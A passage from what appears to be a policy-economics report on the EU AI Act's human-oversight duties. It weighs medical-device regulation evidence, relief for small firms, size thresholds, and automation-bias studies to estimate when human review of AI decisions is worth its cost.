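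Stern attributed the delay to unfamiliar procedures and suggested that timely official guidance could reduce it. This supports European start-up associations' complaint about missing AI standards. Her findings on small firms are less conclusive, because a firm with little money may avoid risky new products whatever the regulator does. The approvals she studied also predate the FDA's Breakthrough Devices Program, which offers some novel products a faster route.

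Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happened when the FDA moved whole types of device to a lower risk class. Class III devices need premarket approval with clinical evidence, Class II devices usually have to be substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and most makers of Class I devices only have to register. Rogers cites a survey of 204 mostly early-stage firms that put the average cost at $75 million for Class III and $24 million for Class II.

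The study covers 12 device types, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, and a larger group that moved from Class II to Class I. Rogers compared them with devices that had a similar earlier record, devices that treat similar conditions, and devices that the FDA moved only later. The groups had followed similar trends before the moves, which makes it more likely that the rules caused the later differences.

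| Outcome | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Patents and new devices up 140% to 337% | Patents up 62%, not significant in the preferred comparison |
| Entry of new firms | Up 600%, from device submissions | Up 72%, from patents |
| Price of procedures using the device | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Safety | No consistent change in serious events | Hospitalisations down 61% to 71% |

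The 600% increase is from a low base. Before the change, a typical device type attracted one new firm every ten years. Afterwards, it attracted about seven. The increase could still matter a great deal in a market with only a few suppliers.

Small and inexperienced firms responded most. Firms with the least experience of FDA delays submitted about 850% more new devices after a move from Class III to Class II, compared with about 50% more for the most experienced firms. Patenting rose most among the third of firms with the fewest assets. Rogers also checked 20 new makers of spinal implants and found that only one was a subsidiary, so large companies were not simply entering under new names. Rogers's 2023 draft of *Regulating the Innovators* also found the largest increases among small and inexperienced firms.

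Rogers attributes the surprising improvement in safety partly to lawsuits. When a device moved to Class I, its maker lost a legal defence that came with FDA clearance. Large companies then had more to lose from injuring patients, and their safety record improved most. Small companies gained most from the lighter rules, but the threat of a lawsuit affects them less because they can go bankrupt before paying full damages.

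Some results are fragile. The price estimate uses only 15 device types, which a language model matched to medical procedures. When human coders did the matching, the estimated price fall was about 13%. For moves from Class III to Class II, hospitalisations appeared to rise in the preferred comparison, but the rise was not statistically significant. In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, Fiedler summarised an earlier draft's results on adverse events for this group as "mixed signs, somewhat noisy".

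These results also do not show that stricter rules would have the opposite effect, because the FDA chose established products whose risks it considered low. For high-risk products, strict testing may be worthwhile. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, used differences between European and American device rules to model the trade-off between learning about a product and delaying it. They estimated that American testing was close to the best level and that the EU, under its old directives, would have benefited from more testing.

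It is still uncertain whether the 2017 regulation has delivered that gain. Reports of serious incidents rose by more than 20% between 2022 and 2024, while reports of corrective action rose by about 1%. MedTech Europe takes this as a sign of redundant reporting. The European Commission takes it as a sign of greater capacity to detect problems, but cannot tell whether devices have become safer, since most of those in use came to market under the old rules.

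### Exit and market concentration

A market can become more concentrated because new rules drive small firms out, or because large firms were already buying them. Suppose four large manufacturers each have 20% of a market and ten small ones have 2% each. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration is then 1,640. If five small firms close and the large ones share their customers equally, the index rises to 2,045. If one large firm buys the same five, it rises to 2,120. These figures are too close to tell from the index alone which happened. Even a record of the mergers would not show whether the rules were responsible, because the small firms might have sold to avoid the cost of certification.

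To separate these causes, a researcher needs to know how the market was changing before 2017, which firms left afterwards and where their customers went. Siemens Healthineers, Philips and GE HealthCare, for example, lead the market for high-end imaging, but they already did long before 2017. The European Commission had only fragmentary data from before the regulation. Azamatov and colleagues add that sales statistics don't cover devices that manufacturers withdrew, delayed or never submitted.

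Azamatov and colleagues argue that fewer firms can compete in the segments that demand the most clinical evidence, because many small firms have no clinical or regulatory staff. This is plausible, but they have no data on individual firms to test it. They also found that sales of implants and diagnostic tests grow by roughly 4% to 8% a year, compared with 15% to 20% for digital health and wearables, which mostly face lighter rules. They warn against attributing the difference to regulation, since implants are a mature market and digital health started from a small base.

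The European data show that certification is expensive, but not that it has concentrated the market. The American data show that lighter rules bring in more firms, which is good evidence that approval costs keep some out. But Rogers did not measure market shares, and a market can gain several small firms while its leaders keep nearly all the sales.

Better evidence may come from Eudamed, the EU's device database, where registration of manufacturers, devices and certificates became mandatory in May 2026. Researchers could follow software that Rule 11 moved to a higher class and compare it with devices whose class did not change. The comparison would miss any firm that left the market before registration began.

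### Costs before and after the sale

Manufacturers pay most of the cost of device certification before their first sale. Based on the Commission's averages, a first quality-system certificate and five years of upkeep cost about €1 million, with 64% paid at the start. For a product certificate, the initial share is 72%. Human oversight costs, by contrast, mostly recur. The official 2021 estimate is €7,764, of which €6,400 is a salary that the deployer pays every year. If the remaining €1,364 is a one-off cost, 96% of the five-year total is recurring.

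The timing matters most when a firm does not know whether its product will sell. A start-up that pays €616,981 for a certificate cannot recover the money if no hospital buys the device. If one product in three succeeds, the firm spends €1.85 million on certificates for each success. A recruitment agency that finds its CV tool useless can cancel the licence and put the consultant back on other work. Oversight is therefore less of a barrier to trying an AI system than certification is to launching a device, but the firm must keep paying for oversight as long as it uses the system.

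The evidence from medical devices applies most directly to small makers of medical AI, who need a notified body to certify their products and may have to wait for one. It applies less to the CV tool's vendor, which must write similar documentation but can check its own compliance and sell without a certificate. It is a poor guide to what deployers will pay, because the surveys of certification costs cover manufacturers, not the hospitals that use their products.

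Importers and distributors of devices are a somewhat better comparison. Like a deployer, they did not design the product but have yearly duties, in their case checking that devices comply with the rules. In the survey for the European Commission, they spent an average of about €33,000 a year, excluding one extreme answer in each group. That is at least four times the €5,000 to €8,000 the Commission expected a deployer to spend on overseeing an AI system. The difference may simply reflect the number of products they handle. Also, 12 importers and 24 distributors reported no additional cost.

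For the same medical AI product, the manufacturer pays for certification before the first sale, and the hospital pays for overseers afterwards. Strong clinical evidence might justify a lower review rate, so some of the manufacturer's spending could reduce the time hospital staff spend on review. But the hospital would still need someone with the authority to overrule the system.

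## Relief by firm size

The AI Act gives small firms several concessions, and the Digital Omnibus extended some of them to small mid-caps. None removes the duty to design a system so that people can oversee it, or the duty to staff that oversight. Most of the concessions cut a provider's paperwork, so the vendor of the CV tool gains more from them than the recruitment agency that uses it.

### The AI Act's concessions

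An SME has fewer than 250 staff and either sales of up to €50 million or assets of up to €43 million. For small mid-caps, the amended Act uses the limits in a 2025 Commission recommendation. *Proposed changes to the GDPR under Omnibus IV* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, lists these as fewer than 750 staff and either sales of up to €150 million or assets of up to €129 million. In a recital reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, lawmakers reasoned that small mid-caps tend to grow faster than SMEs but struggle with paperwork in much the same way.

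| Concession | SME | Small mid-cap |
|---|---|---|
| Short form for technical documentation | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified quality management system | Yes, if independent of other firms | No |
| National sandbox | Priority and free access | No priority or free access guaranteed |
| EU-level sandbox, if the AI Office sets one up | Priority | Priority |
| Lower fees for conformity assessment | Yes | Not required |
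| Lower ceiling on fines | For every breach | Not for prohibited practices |
| Exemption from Article 14 or 26 | No | No |

The documentation form is the simplest of these. The official text published by the Future of Life Institute requires the Commission to write the form and notified bodies to accept it.

Simplified quality management could save a vendor more, because setting up a quality system was the largest item in the 2021 cost study. Article 63 originally offered it only to microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff. The Omnibus opened it to all SMEs without partner or linked enterprises. A start-up 30% owned by another company would normally be excluded, though stakes held by venture capital funds and some other investors do not count. An earlier plan, available on IPEX, the EU parliaments' document exchange, had included small mid-caps. Small mid-caps now have only a general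 rule in Article 17 that a provider's quality system should be proportionate to its size. The savings depend on guidelines that the Commission must write.

Article 63 still rules out any exemption from human oversight. Its second paragraph, in the consolidated text of July 2026 (European Commission, *Article 63*), preserves every other obligation in the Act and lists Article 14 by number. A ten-person vendor may therefore write shorter procedures, but it must build the same override controls as a large competitor. Article 26 is not listed but is also preserved, so an SME that uses a high-risk system must still assign someone competent to oversee it.

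The European Commission's *Article 62* requires lower conformity assessment fees for SMEs, in proportion to their size. This doesn't help the CV tool's vendor, because it doesn't need a notified body. It should help small makers of medical AI a little, though most of their certification costs come from their own work.

### Sandboxes and fines

A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a company develops and tests an AI system under an authority's supervision before selling it. According to *AI regulatory sandboxes*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, officials examine new legal questions with the company and record the results in an exit report. Under the European Commission's *Article 58*, SMEs take part free of charge, apart from exceptional costs. Taking part could replace several thousand euros' worth of legal advice for a small vendor.

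The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) gave August 2026 as the deadline for every member state to have a sandbox. The Omnibus moved the deadline to August 2027, four months before the duties for hiring tools begin. If a sandbox opens at the deadline, a vendor that joins on the first day will have only four months to take part and act on what it learns.

Ahern (2025), a law professor at Trinity College Dublin, doubts that companies will find regulatory sandboxes attractive. Authorities cannot relax the law for participants, and a firm that completes the programme gets no presumption that its system complies. Firms may also worry about showing confidential information to a regulator. A firm that followed a published standard would get the presumption of compliance without joining a sandbox.

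Small mid-caps have priority only in the EU-level sandbox, which would cover AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. Few small mid-caps provide either kind of system. A firm with 400 staff that builds hiring software on an OpenAI model would have to apply to a national sandbox, without priority.

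The fine ceilings differ more sharply by size. For breaches of a provider's or deployer's main duties, including oversight, the limit is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Large companies face whichever is higher, while SMEs and small mid-caps face whichever is lower, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII*. The recruitment agency, with sales of €1 million, risks at most €30,000, and a small mid-cap with sales of €150 million risks at most €4.5 million. If the mid-cap outgrows its category, its ceiling rises to €15 million.

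A low cap on fines protects a small firm from ruin, but it may also make ignoring the law profitable. The Commission estimates that oversight costs €5,000 to €8,000 a year. At that cost, skipping oversight would save the agency money unless its yearly chance of receiving the maximum fine exceeded 17% to 27%. The agency has other reasons to comply, since authorities can also order it to stop using the tool and rejected applicants might sue.

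For deployers, guidance may be worth more than any of these concessions. The amended Article 96 requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, with particular attention to SMEs, small mid-caps and local public authorities. Good guidelines would save each agency from paying a lawyer to work out what "necessary competence" means, but they would not cover the cost of the consultant's four hours a week.

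### How other laws treat small firms

The United States charges smaller companies less to review medical devices. A company with sales of up to $100 million pays the FDA a quarter of the standard fee for most applications. In the 2025 fiscal year, this cut the fee from $24,335 to $6,084 for an application to show that a device is equivalent to one already on sale. The saving of $18,251 is less than 0.1% of the $24 million that firms in the survey cited by Rogers spent on average to bring a Class II device to market. A company with sales of up to $30 million pays nothing for its first premarket approval application, which saved it $540,783 that year. That is a large sum for a start-up, but it is under 1% of the $75 million that firms spent on average to bring a Class III device to market.

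The GDPR exempts organisations with fewer than 250 staff from keeping a written record of how they process personal data, unless the processing is risky, involves sensitive data or is more than occasional. Almost every employer processes payroll data each month, which is more than occasional, so the exemption has been nearly useless in practice.

In 2025 the Commission proposed widening the exemption from record-keeping, so that organisations below a higher size limit would need records only for high-risk processing. In May 2025 Euronews (2025) described a draft with a limit of 500 staff, and the published proposal raised it to 750. A Council of the EU (2025) document shows that some governments asked for 1,000, which became the final figure. Parliament approved the change in November 2026 as part of the Omnibus IV package, though the Council still had to adopt it formally, according to the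 European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026).

The new limit doesn't match the one in the AI Act. A company with 850 staff and sales of €120 million would be a small mid-cap for data protection but a large company under the AI Act, unless the Commission changes its recommendation. Hacker and colleagues found that SMEs already have trouble working out which EU rules apply to a particular use of AI. A second definition of "small mid-cap" makes that harder for the larger firms the category was meant to help.

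The savings look modest. První zprávy's *Evropská unie chce omezit byrokracii. Úlevy mají získat i větší podniky* (2026), a Czech news report, puts them at €380 million a year and the number of small mid-caps at nearly 38,000, based on Commission estimates. If these firms received all of the savings, each would gain about €10,000 a year. This figure overstates their gain because smaller firms also benefit. The estimate of 38,000 also predates the higher limits.

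AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, warned of a "massive erosion of data protection". But Le Monde Informatique's *RGPD : le registre allégé pour les entreprises* (2026) reports that firms must still keep records of high-risk activities. In its amendments, the European Parliament wanted to narrow this duty further, to high-risk processing that is also a core activity. Even under that version, the recruitment agency would probably have to document how its software ranks applicants, since ranking is central to its business and may keep people from getting jobs. It could stop documenting its payroll. Article 22, on automated decisions, has no exemption for small firms.

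Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first enacted, gave small deployers more relief. A firm with fewer than 50 full-time staff did not need a risk management programme, an impact assessment or a public summary of its high-risk systems if it used the system as the developer intended, did not train it on the firm's own data, and gave consumers access to the developer's impact assessment. But if the system contributed to a decision against someone, firms of every size had to offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. The exemption therefore removed fixed costs for small deployers but left them the cost of handling each appeal.

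A legal exemption may also fail to help a small firm if its customers require the same work by contract. EU lawmakers tried to prevent this in the law on sustainability reporting, which covers companies with at least 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover, according to Mondaq's *Europe strikes a deal*. Those companies need data from their suppliers. Under the lawmakers' agreement, suppliers with fewer than 1,000 employees can refuse requests that go beyond a voluntary standard for SMEs, according to ESG Today's *EU Lawmakers Strike Deal to Cut Sustainability Reporting, Due Diligence Laws*. The AI Act has no such protection. If it exempted the agency from oversight, a large employer could still insist on oversight, and Anthropic's usage policy would still require a qualified reviewer.

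### The case for relief

Brock and Evans (1985) make a general economic argument for lighter rules for small firms in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*. When compliance has a fixed cost, a uniform rule costs small firms more per unit of output, while the harm it prevents may grow with output. For firms below some size, the rule can therefore cost society more than the harm it prevents.

Suppose oversight has a fixed cost of €50,000 a year and prevents €5 of harm per decision, net of the cost of the reviewer's time. It is then worthwhile for any firm that makes more than 10,000 decisions a year. A staffing group that makes 2 million decisions prevents €10 million of harm, while a small agency that makes 2,000 prevents €10,000, a fifth of its fixed cost. If the agency passes that cost on, its clients pay more for the protection than it is worth. If the agency closes, applicants may have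 to rely on the larger group.

If the fixed cost is €5,000, however, the break-even point falls to 1,000 decisions, and the agency should do the oversight. The case for exempting small firms therefore weakens as the fixed cost falls, and a regulator that can lower that cost may not need an exemption.

This argument is also about the number of decisions, for which headcount is a rough substitute. A regulator can check a payroll more easily than count a firm's automated decisions. But the substitute is particularly poor for AI, because software lets a few people affect many others. If a ten-person vendor supplies 200 agencies and each ranks 2,000 applicants a year, its tool ranks 400,000 people a year. A supermarket chain with 5,000 staff might use the same tool on 10,000 applicants. A headcount exemption would free the vendor but leave the supermarket chain with all the duties.

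### The harm from a small firm's mistake

An applicant whom the CV tool wrongly rejects loses the same interview whether the agency has 12 staff or 12,000. Small firms may make more mistakes, since they have fewer specialists to notice faults and fewer cases to learn from. Applicants usually cannot tell how many people a recruiter employs, so they could not avoid the exempt firms.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. The total harm from a small firm's decisions can be too low to justify a large fixed cost, even if the harm to each person is as serious as it would be at a larger firm. Someone who wants regulation to produce the greatest net benefit will exempt the agency, but someone who regards a fair hearing as a right will not, because that right can't depend on the number of other applicants. Colorado's compromise partly satisfies both by cutting the paperwork and still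 letting the individual appeal.

An exemption can also shift business to the exempt firm. If the agency saves €3.20 per applicant by skipping review, it can undercut a larger competitor that has to do it. Some employers would switch to the agency, more applicants would then go without review, and the harm that lawmakers accepted because it was small would grow.

### What thresholds do to growth

A firm just below a size limit has a reason to stay there. Suppose a set of duties costs each firm with 50 or more employees €40,000 a year, and each extra employee would otherwise add €5,000 to annual profit. A firm with 49 staff would reduce its profit by hiring one more, and would gain only by hiring more than eight. Firms that would otherwise have had 50 to 56 staff therefore stay at 49.

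The best-known evidence comes from France, where many labour laws start to apply at 50 employees, including duties to set up a works council and share profits with staff. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*. Without a threshold, the number of firms should fall smoothly as size increases, but they found too many firms just below 50 employees and too few just above. They used the size of this distortion to estimate how costly employers considered the laws.

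They estimated that the laws cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. Their main estimate of the loss to the economy was 3.4% of GDP, assuming that French wages do not fully adjust, and the loss fell to 1.3% if wages could fall freely. They estimated that workers lost most, although the law places the duties on firms with 50 or more staff, because these firms hired fewer people and wages fell. Large firms lost less. Small firms gained, since they could hire at the lower wages without having the duties.

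The two GDP figures show how strongly the total depends on assumptions about wages. The study also covers a bundle of laws, some of which benefit employees in ways GDP does not measure. Some firms might stay under 50 employees only on paper, by using contractors or misreporting their staff, in which case the measured distortion would overstate the growth they gave up.

The AI Act's thresholds should matter much less. At 250 staff, a firm loses priority in the national sandbox, simplified quality management and some fee discounts. At 750, it also loses the short documentation form and the lower fine ceiling. Its oversight duties don't change at either threshold. The small mid-cap category exists to avoid what A&O Shearman's *EP reaches provisional agreement on simplified rules for small mid-cap companies* calls "cliff-edge" increases in obligations. It splits one large increase into two smaller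 ones, and the second affects fewer firms.

A full exemption from Article 26 for SMEs would create a much bigger jump in costs at the size threshold. The Commission's figure of €5,000 to €8,000 would hardly stop a firm with 249 staff from growing. But if that firm were a lender reviewing 500,000 applications a year at €3.20 each, the exemption would be worth €1.6 million a year. The lender could then stay below the threshold by automating more of its work instead of hiring, contrary to the purpose of an oversight law.

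### Which firms spend most

If compliance costs are fixed, the smallest firms should spend the largest share of their budgets on compliance, but American data show a different pattern. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) estimates how much of the wage bill pays for work on complying with government rules. It combines records of occupations and wages at individual workplaces with descriptions of what each occupation does.

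Between 2002 and 2014, the average cost was 1.34% of the wage bill. This share rose with workplace size up to about 500 employees and then fell, so mid-sized workplaces had the highest costs relative to wages.

The falling share above 500 employees fits a fixed cost spread over more staff, but that does not explain the low share among the smallest firms. Many American rules exempt small employers, and inspectors may visit them less often, so the low share could be a result of this relief rather than a sign that small firms don't need it. The study also counts the wages of employees with compliance tasks but not the fees of outside lawyers and accountants, on whom small firms rely more. It therefore does not refute the claim that a uniform duty would burden the smallest firms most. It does give the EU a good reason to consider firms with several hundred staff, which have outgrown most exemptions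 but are not yet large enough to spread the cost.

The average American employer spends 1.34% of its wage bill on complying with all the rules it faces. If the recruitment agency pays €500,000 a year in wages, the same share is €6,700. Overseeing one CV tool could cost the agency about that much in staff time, based on the Commission's estimate for a single AI system.

### Who pays for each kind of relief

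An exemption costs the government nothing, so its burden falls on the people affected by the decisions. If the CV tool makes a serious error in one ranking in 100 and reviewers would correct half of these errors, then each year ending review saves the agency €6,400 and leaves ten more applicants with a wrong result, unaware that the law exempted the agency from checking.

Lower fees for small firms keep the duty in place but move part of its cost to other companies. The FDA sets its fees to raise a target sum, so larger device makers cover most of the small firms' discount. Many EU notified bodies are private businesses, so one that charges an SME less has to charge others more, accept a lower profit or take on fewer small clients. If it took on fewer, some small manufacturers would be unable to get the discounted service, unless public money made up the difference.

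With a public subsidy, taxpayers pay and applicants keep their protection. A grant of €6,500 a year to each of 10,000 small agencies would cost €65 million. Some of it would go to agencies that would have done the oversight anyway, and an authority would have to check that the others did it. Free places in sandboxes are also a subsidy, in the form of officials' time, but they go to providers. A deployer can take part only as a partner in a provider's application.

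The design of a subsidy also affects who benefits. A flat annual grant gives an agency no reason to cut its prices, so its owners keep the money. A payment of €3.20 for each review would lower the cost of every screening and could reduce prices. If every agency qualified, employers would receive €2.40 of that payment through lower prices, under the elasticities assumed earlier. If only small agencies qualified and they had a small share of the market, the price would hardly change and those agencies would keep nearly all of the payment.

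Shared services reduce the total cost instead of shifting it to others. If 100 agencies each pay €20,000 for an oversight procedure, they spend €2 million. If their trade association commissions one for them all at the same price, each pays €200, plus the cost of adapting the text. Pooling reviewers saves less, because somebody still has to read each file. Firms still pay for oversight and remain bound by the duty. The main obstacle is that agencies competing for the same clients would have to let a common reviewer see their applicants.

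## Scaling oversight by risk

An alternative to relief by headcount is to make oversight depend on the decision, so that people spend their time where a mistake would matter. The earlier test of whether a review is worth its price can then decide which cases a person reads. In symbols, a review is worthwhile when

p × L × d > c

Here p is the chance of an error, L is the loss it causes, d is the chance that the reviewer corrects it, and c is the cost of the review.

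Suppose a review costs €3.20 at a benefits office where 2% of the software's refusals are wrong, each wrong refusal costs the claimant €5,000, and reviewers correct half of them. The expected gain from reviewing a refusal is 0.02 × €5,000 × 0.5, or €50, about 16 times the cost of the review. Suppose the office also uses software to send incoming letters to the right department. The software misdirects 0.5% of them, each mistake causes €20 worth of delay, and reviewers would again catch half. The expected gain from reviewing a letter is €0.05, so the review would cost 64 times what it saved.

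The reviewers' skill hardly matters in either case. Reviewing refusals pays if reviewers catch more than 3.2% of the errors. Reviewing letters would lose money even if they caught every error, because the expected loss per letter is only €0.10. When the expected loss falls between these two cases, skill determines whether review pays. If 2% of a bank's credit card refusals are wrong and each wrong refusal costs the applicant €300, the expected loss is €6 per refusal, and review pays only if reviewers catch more than 53% of the errors.

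### How often reviewers catch errors

Experimental estimates of d range from about 20% to 67%. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites a study in which 40 clinicians examined 200 knee scans for a torn ligament, once with an AI system's diagnosis and once without. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with the AI's help, meaning that a clinician had been right alone but gave a wrong answer after seeing the AI's wrong diagnosis.

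That figure is a share of the few errors that remained, so it sounds worse than it is. Over 8,000 diagnoses, the AI misled clinicians 132 times and corrected them 833 times, and their average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. The AI was wrong in 9.1% of the diagnoses, and clinicians still gave the right answer in roughly 67% of these, which is the value of d. They got 77% of the same cases right without seeing the AI's answer.

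Other experiments found much lower rates. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that in the mammogram experiment with 27 radiologists, very experienced readers were right 45.5% of the time when the suggested rating was wrong, and inexperienced readers 19.8%. In a 2024 study described by the radiologists' society RSNA, physicians who received wrong AI advice were right about a quarter of the time, even though the advice came with explanations. The table applies these rates to the credit card example, where a review has to gain more than €3.20.

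| Reviewers | Right when the AI was wrong | Expected gain per review |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, knee scans | 67% | €4.02 |
| Very experienced readers, mammograms | 45.5% | €2.73 |
| Physicians with general explanations | 26.1% | €1.57 |
| Moderately experienced readers, mammograms | 24.8% | €1.49 |
| Physicians with case-specific explanations | 23.6% | €1.42 |
| Inexperienced readers, mammograms | 19.8% | €1.19 |

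Only the first group would be worth employing to check credit card refusals, but every group would easily pay for itself on benefit refusals. The mammogram figures probably understate how well radiologists do at work, because the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, and few hospitals would keep a system with that error rate.

Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14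 percentage points after adjustment. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, it averaged about 28 points per altered case. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did may have been larger. Since everyone took the course, the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

Professional experience seems to help more reliably. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, a higher level of training cut the odds of automation bias by about 90%, though the sample is too small to trust the exact figure. In the mammogram experiment, experience reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it.

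The time a reviewer takes also affects d. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another 2026 review, reports that people defer to an AI system more when its output is harder to verify. In hiring, *Check the box!* (2023) found that the quality of decisions depended on how thoroughly people checked the tool's output. An employer that cuts review time therefore lowers both c and d. Suppose the benefits office cuts each review from six minutes to 72 seconds and the share of errors caught falls from 50% to 20%. A manager who looks only at the budget will see the cost of a review fall by 80%, from €3.20 to €0.64, but will miss that the gain after costs falls from €46.80 to €19.36.

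Evidence from real consultations is also somewhat reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) describes a trial in which some doctors received an AI system's assessments before seeing patients. Their clinical notes were almost indistinguishable from those of doctors without the system, which suggests that they were not simply copying the assessments. The comparison does not show how they would have responded to a wrong assessment.

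### When review makes decisions worse

Reviewers can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. If s is the chance of that happening and both kinds of mistake are equally costly, the rule becomes

p × d × L − (1 − p) × s × L > c

In the knee-scan study, clinicians gave a wrong answer in about 0.7% of the cases where the AI was right. Even this low rate matters because right outputs are far more common than wrong ones. If reviewers at the benefits office performed like these clinicians, correcting wrong refusals would gain €67 per review and overturning right ones would lose €32, for a net gain of €35. For credit cards, the gain would fall from €4.02 to €2.08, and review would no longer pay for itself. If fewer than about 1% of outputs were wrong, reviewers would introduce more errors than they removed, unless they became more reluctant to overrule such an accurate system.

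In experiments, people and AI working together often do worse than the better of the two would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

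In one of those experiments, the AI identified fake hotel reviews correctly 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In another task from the same experiment, classifying photographs of birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the combination 90%. Paying people to check the AI would therefore add four errors per 100 hotel reviews but prevent 17 per 100 bird photographs. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who know a task better than the AI are also better at judging when to trust it.

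Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. Human-AI combinations beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, the comparison that matters for oversight because a deployer that skips review will use the AI's output as it is. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which favours sending only some cases to people, though the researchers describe the finding as exploratory. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments had divided the work in advance, too few to establish whether doing so helps.

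These averages weight all errors equally. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth paying if she prevents the catastrophic errors.

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies from around the world and argues that people cannot reliably do what any of them require. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". London police who checked live facial recognition matches believed the matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overruled algorithms that recommended releasing a defendant, and in some places their overrides were harsher for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. In Green's view, oversight rules create a false sense of security and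 let agencies and vendors shift blame to front-line staff.

Green would require a public body to show evidence that its proposed oversight works and to win public approval before it adopts an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. It would then have to measure the rule's d instead of assuming it. That demand is sensible, but Green's general claim is too strong. He himself cites child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. And where a mistake costs someone thousands of euros, even reviewers who miss four errors in five are worth their wages, provided they rarely overturn correct decisions.

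### How the law already scales by risk

The AI Act makes the amount of oversight proportionate to risk within the high-risk class, and Article 6(3) lets some systems out of that class altogether. A system used in an area listed in Annex III, such as hiring or public benefits, is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories.
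- It improves the result of work a person has already finished, for example by polishing the language of a report.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating documents.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their reliability or performance at work. A tool that ranks applicants does this. At the benefits office, the software that routes letters would normally qualify for the exemption, but the software that refuses claims would not. Both results match what the rule recommends.

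The European Commission published its draft guidelines on classification in May 2026. Bauer reports that, under the draft, adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot actually overturn the output. This closes a loophole but is hard to enforce, because authorities cannot tell from an organisation chart whether anyone ever overrules the software. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the guidelines are not binding but that national authorities are expected to follow them. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy, the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

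Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which covers federal agencies, assigns each system to one of four impact levels, from little or no impact to very high impact, based on the agency's score on a questionnaire. At the two lower levels, software may decide without a person's direct involvement. At the two upper levels, the 2021 version quoted by Green requires "specific human intervention points", and a person must make the final decision. The directive therefore adds a cost to each decision only where the stakes are high.

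Both systems classify mainly by L, the harm that a wrong decision could do, and to some extent by p. Neither takes much account of d. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act classifies systems as high-risk without considering whether their design encourages over-reliance. They also find a mismatch in responsibility, because the provider has to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but the bias arises at the deployer's workplace, where time pressure and working conditions influence it. Two hospitals could give their staff very different amounts of time to oversee the same high-risk system, and its classification would be the same in both.

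### Four ways to choose cases

Even for a high-risk use, someone has to decide which outputs a person will read. Suppose the benefits office refuses or reduces 30,000 claims a year, 600 of them wrongly. To compare ways of choosing cases, assume that each review costs €3.20, that reviewers correct half of the wrong decisions they see, and that they introduce no new errors.

| Method | Reviews | Cost | Errors corrected | Cost per corrected error |
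|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 30,000 | €96,000 | 300 | €320 |
| Random 5% sample | 1,500 | €4,800 | 15 | €320 |
| Least confident 30% | 9,000 | €28,800 | 180 | €160 |
| Review on appeal | 648 | €2,074 | 30 | €69 |

The third row assumes that the least confident 30% of outputs contain 60% of the errors. The last row assumes that 10% of people who receive a wrong decision appeal it, as do 2% of those who receive a correct one.

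Reviewing a random sample costs at least as much per corrected error as full review, so it is useful mainly because it reveals faults that the office can then correct across all claims. It is also the only one of the three partial methods that gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate, which the office needs before it can apply the rule.

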